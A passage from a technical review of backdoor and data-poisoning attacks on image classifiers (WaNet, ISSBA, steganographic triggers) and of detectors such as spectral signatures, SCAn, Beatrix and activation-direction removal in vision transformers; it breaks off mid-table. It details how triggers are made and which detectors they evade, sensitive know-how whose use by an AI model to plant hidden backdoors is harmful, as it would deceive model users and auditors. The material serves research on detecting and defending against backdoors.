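Other researchers have made similar changes. Pal and colleagues used a 32 × 32 grid on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, so their trigger also shifts each pixel independently. They kept the strength at 0.5 and did not alter the training objective, which suggests they left out noise mode. Their ASR was 98.53%. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a comparison of data poisoning attacks, reused Nguyen and Tran's code but needed about three times as much "noise", presumably meaning a stronger warp.

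| Source | Pictures | Grid size $k$ | Strength $s$ | Noise mode | Pictures with the target warp and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet subset, 224 × 224 | 224 | 1 | No | 5% |
| Pal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 32 | 0.5 | Apparently not | 10% |

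BackdoorBench stays closer to the original. Wu and colleagues class WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls training, and BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* documentation page describes a program that warps pictures while the network trains. The program sets the share of triggered pictures in each batch, the small group of pictures that the network processes at one time. The same picture can be clean in one pass through the data and triggered in the next, whereas in a dataset poisoned before training, each picture stays either clean or triggered.

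Wu and colleagues set the benchmark's "cross ratio", which controls noise mode, to 2. A share of a batch cannot exceed 1, so the 2 presumably means two noisy pictures for each triggered one, as in the original WaNet.

The training schedule may differ more. Nguyen and Tran started with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.01, divided it by ten every 100 passes through the data and trained until the network stopped improving. Wu and colleagues also list the first reduction at pass 100, but their general setting for CIFAR-10 is only 100 passes. If that limit applies to WaNet, training ends before the learning rate falls. BackdoorBench also lets users change the grid size, the warp strength and the share of noisy pictures, so even two WaNet models from the same benchmark can differ.

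These differences could make a modified WaNet easier or harder to detect. A fixed jitter leaves fine grain in the picture that a smooth warp does not, so a detector might find it more easily. Leaving out noise mode might also help the detector, since its absence let Neural Cleanse detect Nguyen and Tran's first networks. But Neural Cleanse failed to remove the backdoor from Huang and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had a jittery trigger and no noise mode.

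## How does ISSBA hide a different trigger in every image?

ISSBA creates its triggers with steganography, the practice of hiding one piece of data inside another. A neural network hides the same text string in every triggered image by changing the image's pixels. These changes are the trigger, and they differ between images because the network adapts them to each image's content.

### Hiding text in the lowest bits

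An older steganographic method hides a message without a neural network. Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as eight binary digits, or bits. Changing the last bit changes the value by only 1, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111), a difference too small to see. The method replaces the last bit of every colour value with one bit of the message.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used this method to make a backdoor trigger from the word "Apple" repeated 100 times. At eight bits per character, this message takes up 4,000 bits, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. When a message was too long, they returned to the start of the picture and overwrote the second-lowest bits. In CIFAR-10, 928 values could therefore change by up to 3 levels and the rest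 by at most 1.

Networks learned this trigger well. On GTSRB, the backdoored network classified 92.6% of stop signs with the hidden text as speed-limit signs. A control run with the same wrong labels but no hidden text produced none of these errors. Longer text was slightly more visible but easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 300 passes through the data with 200 characters and 11 with 600.

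The text is hidden, but the trigger is still a fixed pattern because every triggered picture has the same lowest bits in the same places. The pattern is probably also fragile, since JPEG compression would scramble many of those bits.

### Training an encoder and a decoder

ISSBA uses a sturdier method. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, wanted to hide web links in printed photographs so that a phone camera could read them. They trained two networks together. The encoder receives a picture $x$ and a message $m$ of 100 bits, and computes a change for every colour value, called the residual $R(x, m)$. The encoded picture is

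$$x' = x + R(x, m).$$

The decoder predicts the 100 bits from the encoded picture alone. During training, Tancik and colleagues blurred, warped, recoloured and compressed the encoded pictures before passing them to the decoder, so the encoder had to produce residuals that survive these changes. When they printed or displayed encoded pictures and photographed them, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits.

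Li and colleagues adopted this design for ISSBA, with the residual as the trigger. Training reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = 2.0\,L_R + 1.5\,L_P + 0.5\,L_C + 1.5\,L_M.$$

- $L_R$, the residual loss, penalises the squared size of the pixel changes.
- $L_P$, the perceptual loss, compares the activations that the original and encoded pictures produce in another trained network. This approximates how similar the pictures look to a person.
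- $L_C$, the critic loss, comes from a third network that learns to tell encoded pictures from untouched ones. It penalises the encoder when the critic succeeds.
- $L_M$, the message loss, penalises the bits that the decoder gets wrong.

An encoder that left the image unchanged would do perfectly on the first three losses but would leave the decoder no hidden information to recover. Tancik and colleagues therefore set the weights on those losses to zero at first and raised them only after the decoder had become accurate.

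Once the encoder is trained, the attack no longer needs the decoder. The attacker encodes one string, such as the name of the target label or a random character, into some of the training pictures and gives them the target label. The victim then trains a classifier in the normal way. The classifier is not given the string, so it has to learn what the encoded pictures have in common. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker runs a new picture through the encoder, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

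### How well the attack works

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 ImageNet classes with 100,000 training pictures, and on 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, with about 30,000 training pictures. They compared it with an attack that puts a white square in the corner of the picture and with one that uses a nearly transparent version of that square, which they call the "Blended Attack". All three attacks poisoned 10% of the training pictures.

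| Trigger | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, faces | ASR, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| White square | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Faint square | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

With a poisoning ratio of 2%, ISSBA's ASR was still above 95% on both datasets. ISSBA did much worse in later experiments with fewer poisoned images. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 100 ImageNet classes and on 20 people from VGGFace2, another face dataset. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) gives results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with the poisoned images chosen at random.

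| Source | Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Poisoned pictures | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | 2% | 2,000 | Above 95% |
| Li and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 people | 2% | About 600 | Above 95% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.8% | 400 | 1.5% to 1.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | VGGFace2, 20 people | 4% | 320 | 8.8% to 9.2% |
| *Boosting Backdoor Attack* | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 99 | 1.4% |
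| *Boosting Backdoor Attack* | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 495 | 43.4% |
| *Boosting Backdoor Attack* | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.2% | 199 | 34.3% |
| *Boosting Backdoor Attack* | Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 995 | 85.7% |

The attack failed on VGGFace2 at twice the poisoning ratio that worked on MS-Celeb-1M, so the number of poisoned pictures may matter more than the ratio. The number can't be the only factor, because the attack worked better with 199 poisoned pictures on Tiny-ImageNet than with 400 on ImageNet. The experiments also differ in picture size and training.

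At BackdoorBench's lowest poisoning ratio, 0.1%, an ISSBA model may therefore have hardly any backdoor for a detector to find.

### How invisible is the noise?

Li and colleagues measured invisibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes over all colour values. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Making every change ten times smaller adds 20 decibels.

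| Trigger, on ImageNet | PSNR | Typical change (root of the MSE) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 25.6 | 13.3 levels | 236 levels |
| Faint square | 45.8 | 1.3 levels | 23 levels |
| ISSBA | 27.2 | 11.1 levels | 83 levels |

By these measures, ISSBA is much closer to the plain white square than to the faint one. Its largest change is about a third of the full range from black to white.

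The faint square has such a high PSNR partly because PSNR averages over the whole picture, and the square leaves more than 99% of it unchanged. Inside the square, the typical change is about 15 levels, which is larger than ISSBA's 11. Li and colleagues note that people can still see the faint square easily, especially on a dark background, but that ISSBA's pictures look natural.

A pattern blended over the whole picture would not have this advantage. In the earlier grey-picture example, a blend ratio of 0.2 changed every pixel by 16 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 24. ISSBA would score better than that blended trigger, so its poor result against the paper's "Blended Attack" is weak evidence about full-size blends.

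PSNR also doesn't account for where the changes are. Noise is harder to see in grass than in a clear sky, and Tancik and colleagues admit that their residual is sometimes visible in large smooth areas. Their encoder has a PSNR of 28.5 with 100-bit messages, close to ISSBA's. The PSNR may be this low partly because they designed the encoder to survive printing, which an attacker who submits digital files doesn't need. Li and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not run a viewing test like the one Nguyen and Tran ran for WaNet, so these papers don't show whether ISSBA's or WaNet's triggers are harder to spot.

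Zhu and colleagues point out that someone checking the training data could also notice a wrong label, such as a cat labelled "dog", however well the attacker hides the noise. They tried to avoid this by encoding only pictures that already belonged to the target class. The ASR on ImageNet was then 0.9%, and making the noise eight times stronger raised it to only 1.5%.

### How sample-specific are the triggers?

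Li and colleagues define the term formally. Let $G(x)$ be the triggered version of picture $x$, and $T(G(x))$ the trigger it contains. An attack is sample-specific if and only if, for all pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$x_i \neq x_j \;\Rightarrow\; T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)).$$

This is a weak condition. Two triggers that differ by one level at one pixel satisfy it, even if the classifier treats them identically.

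Whether an attack is sample-specific also depends on what counts as the trigger. If the trigger is the change in pixel values, even a white square is sample-specific, because it brightens a dark corner more than a light one. If it is the attacker's procedure, ISSBA is not sample-specific, since it uses one encoder and one string for every image. Researchers mix the two readings. Wu and colleagues class WaNet as sample-specific, although its warping field never changes, and the blended trigger as sample-agnostic, although its pixel changes depend on the image.

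A year before WaNet, Nguyen and Tran (2020) proposed a stricter standard in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. The difference between two pictures' triggers must exceed a set fraction of the difference between the pictures, and a trigger made for one picture must not work on another. To enforce the second rule, they put mismatched triggers on some training pictures and kept the correct labels. The trained networks correctly classified 88% to 97% of pictures with mismatched triggers, depending on the dataset.

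ISSBA's training includes no such step, but Li and colleagues tested whether its triggers are interchangeable. They added noise to each test image that the encoder had made for another randomly chosen image, instead of the noise made for that image.

| Noise added | ASR, ImageNet | ASR, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Made for this picture | 99.5% | 100% |
| Made for another picture | 23.3% | 98.1% |

On ImageNet, the noise usually has to match the picture, though 23.3% is still far above the roughly zero rate for a network without a backdoor. On faces, almost any noise pattern works on almost any picture. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble one another. They also aligned and cropped the faces, which put eyes and mouths in similar places, so the encoder may have produced similar noise each time. An ISSBA backdoor in a face classifier may therefore behave much like one with a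 fixed pattern, and if a defence fails on it, the differences between triggers may not be the reason.

### What the classifier may have learned

To give new encoded pictures the target label, a classifier must have learned something that they share with the training pictures. Li and colleagues found that this shared signal does not depend much on what the pictures show. They encoded 1,000 photographs from another dataset, Microsoft COCO, and 1,000 pictures of random pixels, and the ASR was at least 99.9% for both. The attack also works when the encoder is trained on a different dataset. An encoder trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces.

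The random pixels are weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier that has learned to associate faint noise with the target label might give that label to pure noise even without the hidden string. Classifying the same images without the hidden string would test this.

The classifier may have become a rough decoder that recognises the string, or it may recognise traces that the encoder leaves whatever the string, much as the first WaNet networks apparently learned resampling artefacts. Every poisoned picture carries both, so ordinary training favours neither. Encoding a different string at test time would separate the two explanations, because the backdoor would still work only if it didn't depend on the original string.

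The shared signal could include a faint pattern that is the same in every picture, but it doesn't have to. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) averaged the changes that various hidden-message methods make to many pictures. For HiDDeN, an encoder and decoder similar to StegaStamp, the average went to zero, although the decoder could read the messages. So a network can detect a message even when the pixel changes share no fixed pattern. Different noise may still have a common effect inside the classifier. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, 2026) found that a single direction in the activations controls the backdoor in each network tested, including those with ISSBA.

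Varying the noise makes learning harder. Zhu and colleagues took the noise from one ISSBA picture and added it unchanged to all the poisoned pictures. They tried three such noise patterns, and each gave a higher ASR than normal ISSBA at every poisoning ratio tested. At 1%, the gap exceeded 30 percentage points. The attacker therefore needs more poisoned pictures when the triggers differ.

### What the attacker has to control

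An ISSBA attacker only has to alter training images and their labels. Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's architecture, loss or training schedule, but can later submit images to the trained model. An encoder trained on one dataset also works on others with the same image size, so the attacker may not have to train one.

In the original WaNet, by contrast, the attacker controls training and can easily include noise mode. An ISSBA attacker could try something similar just by adding correctly labelled images with other strings to the training data, but the standard attack does not do this. A benchmark that compares the two attacks as published therefore compares different training methods as well as different triggers.

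## Do spread-out triggers leave triggered images separable in a network's activations?

Triggered images are separable from clean ones if some score computed from a network's activations is reliably higher for the triggered images. Detectors usually compare images within one predicted class. If a network labels a triggered image of a frog "airplane", the detector compares its activations with those for real airplane images, because only the predicted label is available.

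A triggered frog image's activations can differ from an airplane image's because of the trigger, and also because the picture still shows a frog. Either difference can make the images separable, but both can vary from layer to layer, and one score may detect a difference that another misses. A failed test therefore shows only that one score failed to separate the images in one layer.

### Two ways to score activations

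Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a score for finding poisoned images in a training set. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole set, including any poisoned images.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the activations $a_i$ of each image in a late layer.
3. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean $\bar{a}$.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$, the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
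5. Project each image's centred activations on $v$ and square the result:

$$\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender then deletes the images with the highest scores in each class and retrains the network from scratch.

This score needs no trusted set, but it works only if the triggered images have enough influence on $v$. Suppose they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, and neither group's activations have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that some cut-off then misclassifies less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group, provided that the groups' means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ satisfy

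$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The rarer the triggered images are, the further apart the means have to be.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* tested only small triggers on CIFAR-10 images: single pixels, X shapes and L shapes. In one test, adding airplanes with an altered pixel to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value of that class's activations from 1,194 to 1,613. The paper's outlier score failed to separate triggered images from clean ones when computed on raw pixel values, so the network had apparently amplified the trigger.

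The other score is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a new image with activations $a$ has the distance

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently among clean airplane images, with variances of 4 and 0.04, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. A shift of 1 from the mean is a distance of 1/2 = 0.5 standard deviations in the first activation and 1/0.2 = 5 in the second. Many clean airplane images lie that far from the mean in the first activation, but almost none do in the second.

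The spectral score can miss the second shift. If 10% of the images in the class are triggered and the trigger moves each of them by 1 in the second direction, the variance there rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.13. This is far below the variance of 4 in the first direction, so $v$ stays in the first direction, where clean and triggered images look alike. The shift would have to exceed about 6.6 for $v$ to turn towards it.

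The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, because the detector must estimate and invert a covariance matrix. A ResNet-18 has 512 activations in the last layer before classification, and a few dozen trusted images are too few to estimate how those activations vary together.

### The tests in the attack papers

Nguyen and Tran tried the spectral approach on 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 images from a WaNet model. They plotted how strongly each image's activations correlated with the top singular vector, and the two histograms overlapped so much that they called the groups "completely inseparable". A shortage of triggered images can't explain the overlap, because they made up 19% of the images, compared with 9% when Tran and colleagues plotted the same correlations for small marks.

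Nguyen and Tran suggest that in older attacks a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger and account for most of the difference in activations between clean and triggered images, whereas WaNet has no such neurons. As evidence, they report that as they pruned the neurons that clean images activate least, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate.

This explanation is incomplete, because a singular vector can combine all the neurons in a layer. If a trigger moves each of 512 activations by 0.5, the total shift is 0.5 × √512 ≈ 11.3, which is larger than a shift of 10 in a single neuron, so a spectral signature can exist without dominant neurons. The overlap would also be consistent with the two-dimensional example, where the trigger causes an unusual shift that is too small to determine $v$.

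Li and colleagues used an ISSBA model to compute spectral scores for 50 clean and 50 triggered images. The clean images had unexpectedly high scores, and the researchers concluded that ISSBA interferes with spectral scoring.

The result may depend more on the number of poisoned images than on the trigger. Along $v$, the mean of a mixed class lies closer to the larger group, so the smaller group gets higher scores. At the 10% poisoning ratio that Li and colleagues used, the target class held about 10,000 triggered ImageNet images and 500 clean ones. If they computed the mean and $v$ from that class, a typical clean image would be 20 times as far from the mean as a typical triggered one, and its squared score would be 400 times as high. The groups would then be separable, but with the order reversed. If they used only the 100 test images, the mean would lie halfway between the groups and the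 scores would be about equal, however far apart the groups were.

The same problem affects patch triggers. At a 10% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, about half of the target class's images are triggered, and the guarantee Tran and colleagues proved no longer applies.

### Other layers

Many detectors use only the layer just before the final classification step. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, asked whether this is the best layer to use. In each layer, they averaged the activations of clean images from the target class to get a centroid, then measured the cosine similarity between this centroid and the activations of other images. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

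In the second half of the network, clean airplanes moved towards the "airplane" centroid earlier than triggered images did. The gap was widest in one of these later layers and often narrowed afterwards. On GTSRB, images with a patch trigger were similar to clean ones by the last layer examined.

Their detector uses clean images to find the layer where similarity to the centroid rises most. It adds up a new image's similarities in that layer and the two before it, and flags the image if the sum is unusually low. They found 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean to be a reasonable cut-off.

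Jebreel and colleagues compared this with two older detectors. Activation clustering reduces each class's activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analysis) tests whether two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance fit the class better than one. In each cell below, the first number is the share of triggered images the detector flagged, and the second is the share of clean images it flagged by mistake.

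| Dataset | Detector | Patch | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Layer-wise cosine | 99.4% / 1.4% | 100% / 1.6% | 91.0% / 1.5% | 99.0% / 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCAn | 96.6% / 0.8% | 100% / 0.0% | 98.6% / 1.1% | 99.9% / 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering | 99.5% / 31.1% | 100% / 30.7% | 99.2% / 32.4% | 99.9% / 34.2% |
| GTSRB | Layer-wise cosine | 100% / 6.2% | 100% / 6.7% | 100% / 6.5% | 100% / 5.4% |
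| GTSRB | SCAn | 46.1% / 2.6% | 46.0% / 4.0% | 54.1% / 1.9% | 96.9% / 0.2% |
| GTSRB | Activation clustering | 0.3% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 5.7% | 0.4% / 25.9% | 99.1% / 17.5% |

The cosine score separated triggered images from clean ones for all three spread-out triggers, and SCAn also did so on CIFAR-10. Separability depended more on the dataset than on the trigger. On GTSRB, the older detectors missed most or all of the patch-triggered images but caught nearly all the ISSBA ones, the opposite of what we would expect if spreading out the trigger hid it.

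The cosine detector may do so well because it responds to the frog rather than the trigger. It flags images whose middle-layer activations do not yet resemble those of airplanes, which would be true of a triggered frog whatever the trigger looked like. It might equally flag a clean frog that the network mistook for an airplane.

### Other statistics

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that comparing average activations can fail even when triggered images are processed differently. Their detector, Beatrix, looks at how the channels of a layer vary together. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces as it scans the image. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the channels and its columns are positions in the image, the Gram matrix is

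$$G = VV^\top.$$

Each entry of $G$ is computed by multiplying two channels position by position and adding the products. Take an example with two channels and two positions. On a clean image, the channels are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so they are active in different places. On a triggered image, both are (2, 0). Each channel's average is 1 in both cases, so a detector that uses averages cannot distinguish the two images. The Gram entry for the pair is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 on the clean image and 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 on the triggered one.

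Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying, which gives more weight to the largest ones:

$$G^{p} = \big(V^{p} (V^{p})^\top\big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $V^p$ denotes $V$ with each activation raised to the power $p$, and the root applies to each entry of the product. Ma and colleagues used powers up to 4 in most experiments because higher powers hardly improved detection.

For each entry, Beatrix computes the median over about 30 trusted images of the predicted class, and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. An entry adds to an image's score only if it lies more than 10 median absolute deviations from the median, and it adds more the further it lies beyond that range. Using medians makes the score less sensitive to odd values in a small trusted set. It also avoids assuming that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, since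 about 60% of them failed a statistical test for one.

When Ma and colleagues ran WaNet on CIFAR-10 with its published code, Beatrix detected the triggered images with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 89.9% of them while flagging 5% of clean images. On ISSBA, using the ImageNet model that Li and colleagues had released, it caught 98.5% of triggered images, and its precision of 99.0% implies that it flagged about 1% of clean ones. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it caught 97.2% of triggered images and flagged about 3% of clean ones. The triggers can't be ranked from these results because the datasets and cut-offs differ, but all three kinds left measurable traces.

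SCAn caught only 45.8% of the ISSBA images in the same ImageNet experiment. Ma and colleagues show that its test statistic is a weighted Mahalanobis distance. With $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ triggered images in a class, and a Mahalanobis distance $d$ between their means, it equals

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, d^2.$$

For $d = 5$ and 900 clean images, the statistic is 2,250 with 100 triggered images but about 25 with one. SCAn therefore has to process many attacks, roughly 50 by its developers' estimate, before it can reliably detect the next one.

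TED, short for Topological Evolution Dynamics, replaces distances with ranks. For an image that the network calls "airplane", it sorts the trusted images in each layer by their distance from the new image and records the position of the nearest airplane. *TED-LaST* (2025) writes the resulting list for $N$ layers as

$$\text{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)].$$

A real airplane might have the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, and a triggered frog 9, 14, 6, 1. The frog is close to the airplanes only in the last layer. An outlier detector trained on the rank lists of clean images flags lists like the frog's. Ranks do not depend on the scale of the activations, which can differ greatly between layers, but they do depend on which trusted images are available. *TED++* (2025) adapts the method to very small trusted sets by ranking each image relative to the boundary of a tube-shaped region around its class.

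### Does the trigger's spread reduce separability?

In a comparison on CIFAR-10 in *SCR* (2026), blended triggers were easier to detect than patches, the opposite of what we would expect if spreading a trigger over the image made it harder to separate. The comparison includes SPECTRE, a successor to the spectral score that first rescales the activations by a robust estimate of their normal covariance. The cells again give the shares of triggered and clean images flagged.

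| Detector | Patch, 1% poisoned | Blended, 1% poisoned | WaNet, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 94.8% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 53.6% / 2.4% |
| SCAn | No result | 96.4% / 0.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 62.4% / 3.9% | 96.2% / 4.7% | 58.4% / 4.6% |

Blended triggers were the easiest to detect with both SPECTRE and Beatrix. WaNet was the hardest, even though it had five times as many poisoned images as the others. Still, SPECTRE caught over half of the WaNet images and SCAn caught 90%, so the "completely inseparable" result does not hold for every score. Beatrix caught far fewer WaNet images here than in Ma and colleagues' experiment, at about the same false-alarm rate. The method that *SCR* introduces caught at least 98.2% of the images with each trigger and flagged at most 1.4% of clean ones.

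*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracks how much information the activations carry about the image and the prediction, and combines the differences between clean and triggered images into a "stealth score". A lower score means that the triggered images are better hidden. The patch trigger generally had the lowest score, for example 0.28 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Blended images formed a distinct cluster that hardly mixed with the target class, and WaNet images formed a looser one. The paper attributes this separation to the diffuse triggers, which it finds alter the activations more than a patch does and so would be easier to find.

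The size of the change may matter more than its area. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured typical L2 distances on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, of 1.42 for WaNet, 2.84 for the patch and 4.92 for the blended trigger. SPECTRE and Beatrix detected WaNet least often, the patch more often and the blended trigger most often. Three triggers are too few to establish a pattern, and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in activations. But WaNet's change is smaller than the patch's as well as more spread out, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of spread.

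There is little reason to expect the area a trigger covers to matter in late layers. Networks such as ResNet-18 average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so a signal from one corner and a signal from the whole image can end up in the same activations. Still, images with a blended trigger are not guaranteed to be separable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) discusses separability as an assumption that holds for many attacks but not all.

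### Do near misses in training reduce it?

WaNet also differs from the blended trigger in that its noise mode adds training images whose warps almost match the trigger but which keep their correct labels. To classify these images correctly, the network can only use the differences between them and triggered images to predict the target label. The trigger might therefore change the network's activations less.

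The best evidence for this comes from Nguyen and Tran's earlier input-aware attack, where near misses are images that carry a trigger made for another image. Wu and colleagues class this trigger as local, so the attack tests near misses without a pattern that covers the whole image. It does not completely isolate their effect, because the trigger can still occupy several disconnected parts of the image and differs from one image to the next.

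Ma and colleagues trained such networks with 10% triggered images and 10% near misses. On CIFAR-10, the activations of clean and triggered images were "deeply fused" when plotted along their two main directions of variation. SCAn caught 28.6% of the triggered images, compared with 91.0% when the triggers were ordinary patches. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about 45% of clean images. Beatrix still caught 99.0% of the triggered images and flagged about 5% of clean ones. Near misses may therefore hide the difference in average activations but not the difference in how channels vary together.

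The evidence for WaNet itself is weaker. Nguyen and Tran used only Neural Cleanse to compare networks trained with and without noise mode, so we can't tell from their spectral result what noise mode contributed. Jebreel and colleagues found that SCAn caught WaNet images slightly more often than patch-triggered ones on both datasets. Near misses also can't explain why SCAn struggled with ISSBA on ImageNet, since the standard ISSBA attack doesn't use them.

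A direct test would be to train WaNet networks with and without noise mode, using the same number of triggered images, and apply the same scores to both. The cosine detector caught 99.1% of input-aware images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB, perhaps because near misses can weaken the trigger's effect on the activations without removing the evidence of the image's true class. The test should therefore also include clean frogs that the networks mistake for airplanes. If these scored as high as the triggered frogs, the detector would be responding to the mismatch between the image and its predicted label, whether or not a backdoor had caused it.

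## Where in a network does each kind of trigger take effect?

Someone who has the trigger can find where in the network it acts by running the same pictures through the network with and without it and comparing the activations layer by layer. A score that separates triggered pictures from clean ones does not show this. Karayalçin and colleagues compared activations this way in backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench. They don't offer the method as a defence, because a defender would not have the trigger.

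Their models are trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. Besides BadNets, the blended trigger, WaNet and ISSBA, they studied Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, TrojanNN and BPP. TrojanNN puts a fixed pattern in one part of the image, and BPP slightly reduces the number of colour levels throughout the image.

### How a vision transformer processes a picture

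A vision transformer cuts a picture into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector, called a token. The model in this study, a standard ViT-B-16, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. It also has one token, usually written CLS, that belongs to no tile. This token collects information about the whole picture, and the network chooses a class using only the token's final value.

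The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the tokens instead of replacing them. If $h$ stands for all the token vectors, a block computes, apart from some rescaling,

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

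Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A trigger can change the prediction only if attention carries information about it from the image tokens to the summary token. When a CIFAR picture is enlarged to 224 pixels, the 3 × 3 white square becomes 21 × 21 pixels and overlaps four of the 196 tiles, while a blended cartoon overlaps all of them.

### Finding the backdoor direction

Let $a^l(x)$ be the activations in layer $l$ for a clean picture $x$, and $x'$ the same picture with the trigger. For $n$ such pairs, Karayalçin and colleagues define the backdoor direction as the average difference:

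$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^l(x'_i) - a^l(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the trigger changes them from (1, 2) to (4, 2) in one picture and from (3, 0) to (6, 1) in another. The differences are (3, 0) and (3, 1), so the direction is their average, (3, 0.5). The researchers computed one version of this direction from the summary token alone and another from all the tokens.

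Comparing a triggered frog with the same frog without the trigger avoids a problem with the detectors in the previous section, which compare a triggered frog with real airplanes. This comparison still does not isolate the trigger completely, because in late layers the network has begun to process the triggered frog as an airplane. The difference there also includes whatever the network normally computes for airplanes.

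### Does the direction control the backdoor?

A difference in activations might be a side effect that doesn't affect the network's output. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this first by steering, which means changing the activations while the network runs. They added the direction to the activations of clean pictures in one layer and counted how many the network then gave the target label. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered pictures and counted how many the network again labeled correctly.

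The researchers averaged the results over the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%. For each model, they used the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer. Adding the direction to the summary token gave 67.6% of clean pictures the target label, and adding it to all tokens gave 93.7% that label. Subtracting it from the summary token restored the correct label for 21.3% of triggered pictures, and subtracting it from all tokens did so for 53.8%, compared with 2.1% correctly labeled without steering. The researchers did not tune the strength or steer in several layers at once, so better settings might well have had a larger effect.

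Their other test removes the direction from the weights. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat r^\top$ gives zero on the right, because $\hat r^\top \hat r = 1$. The new matrix's output therefore has no component along $\hat r$, and its components in every perpendicular direction stay the same.

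Removal cut the average ASR over the 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. The table shows the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning. "Recall" is the share of clean pictures from one class, apparently the target, that the network recognises.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered pictures classified correctly after | Recall before | Recall after |
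|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 91% | 70% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 90% | 0% |
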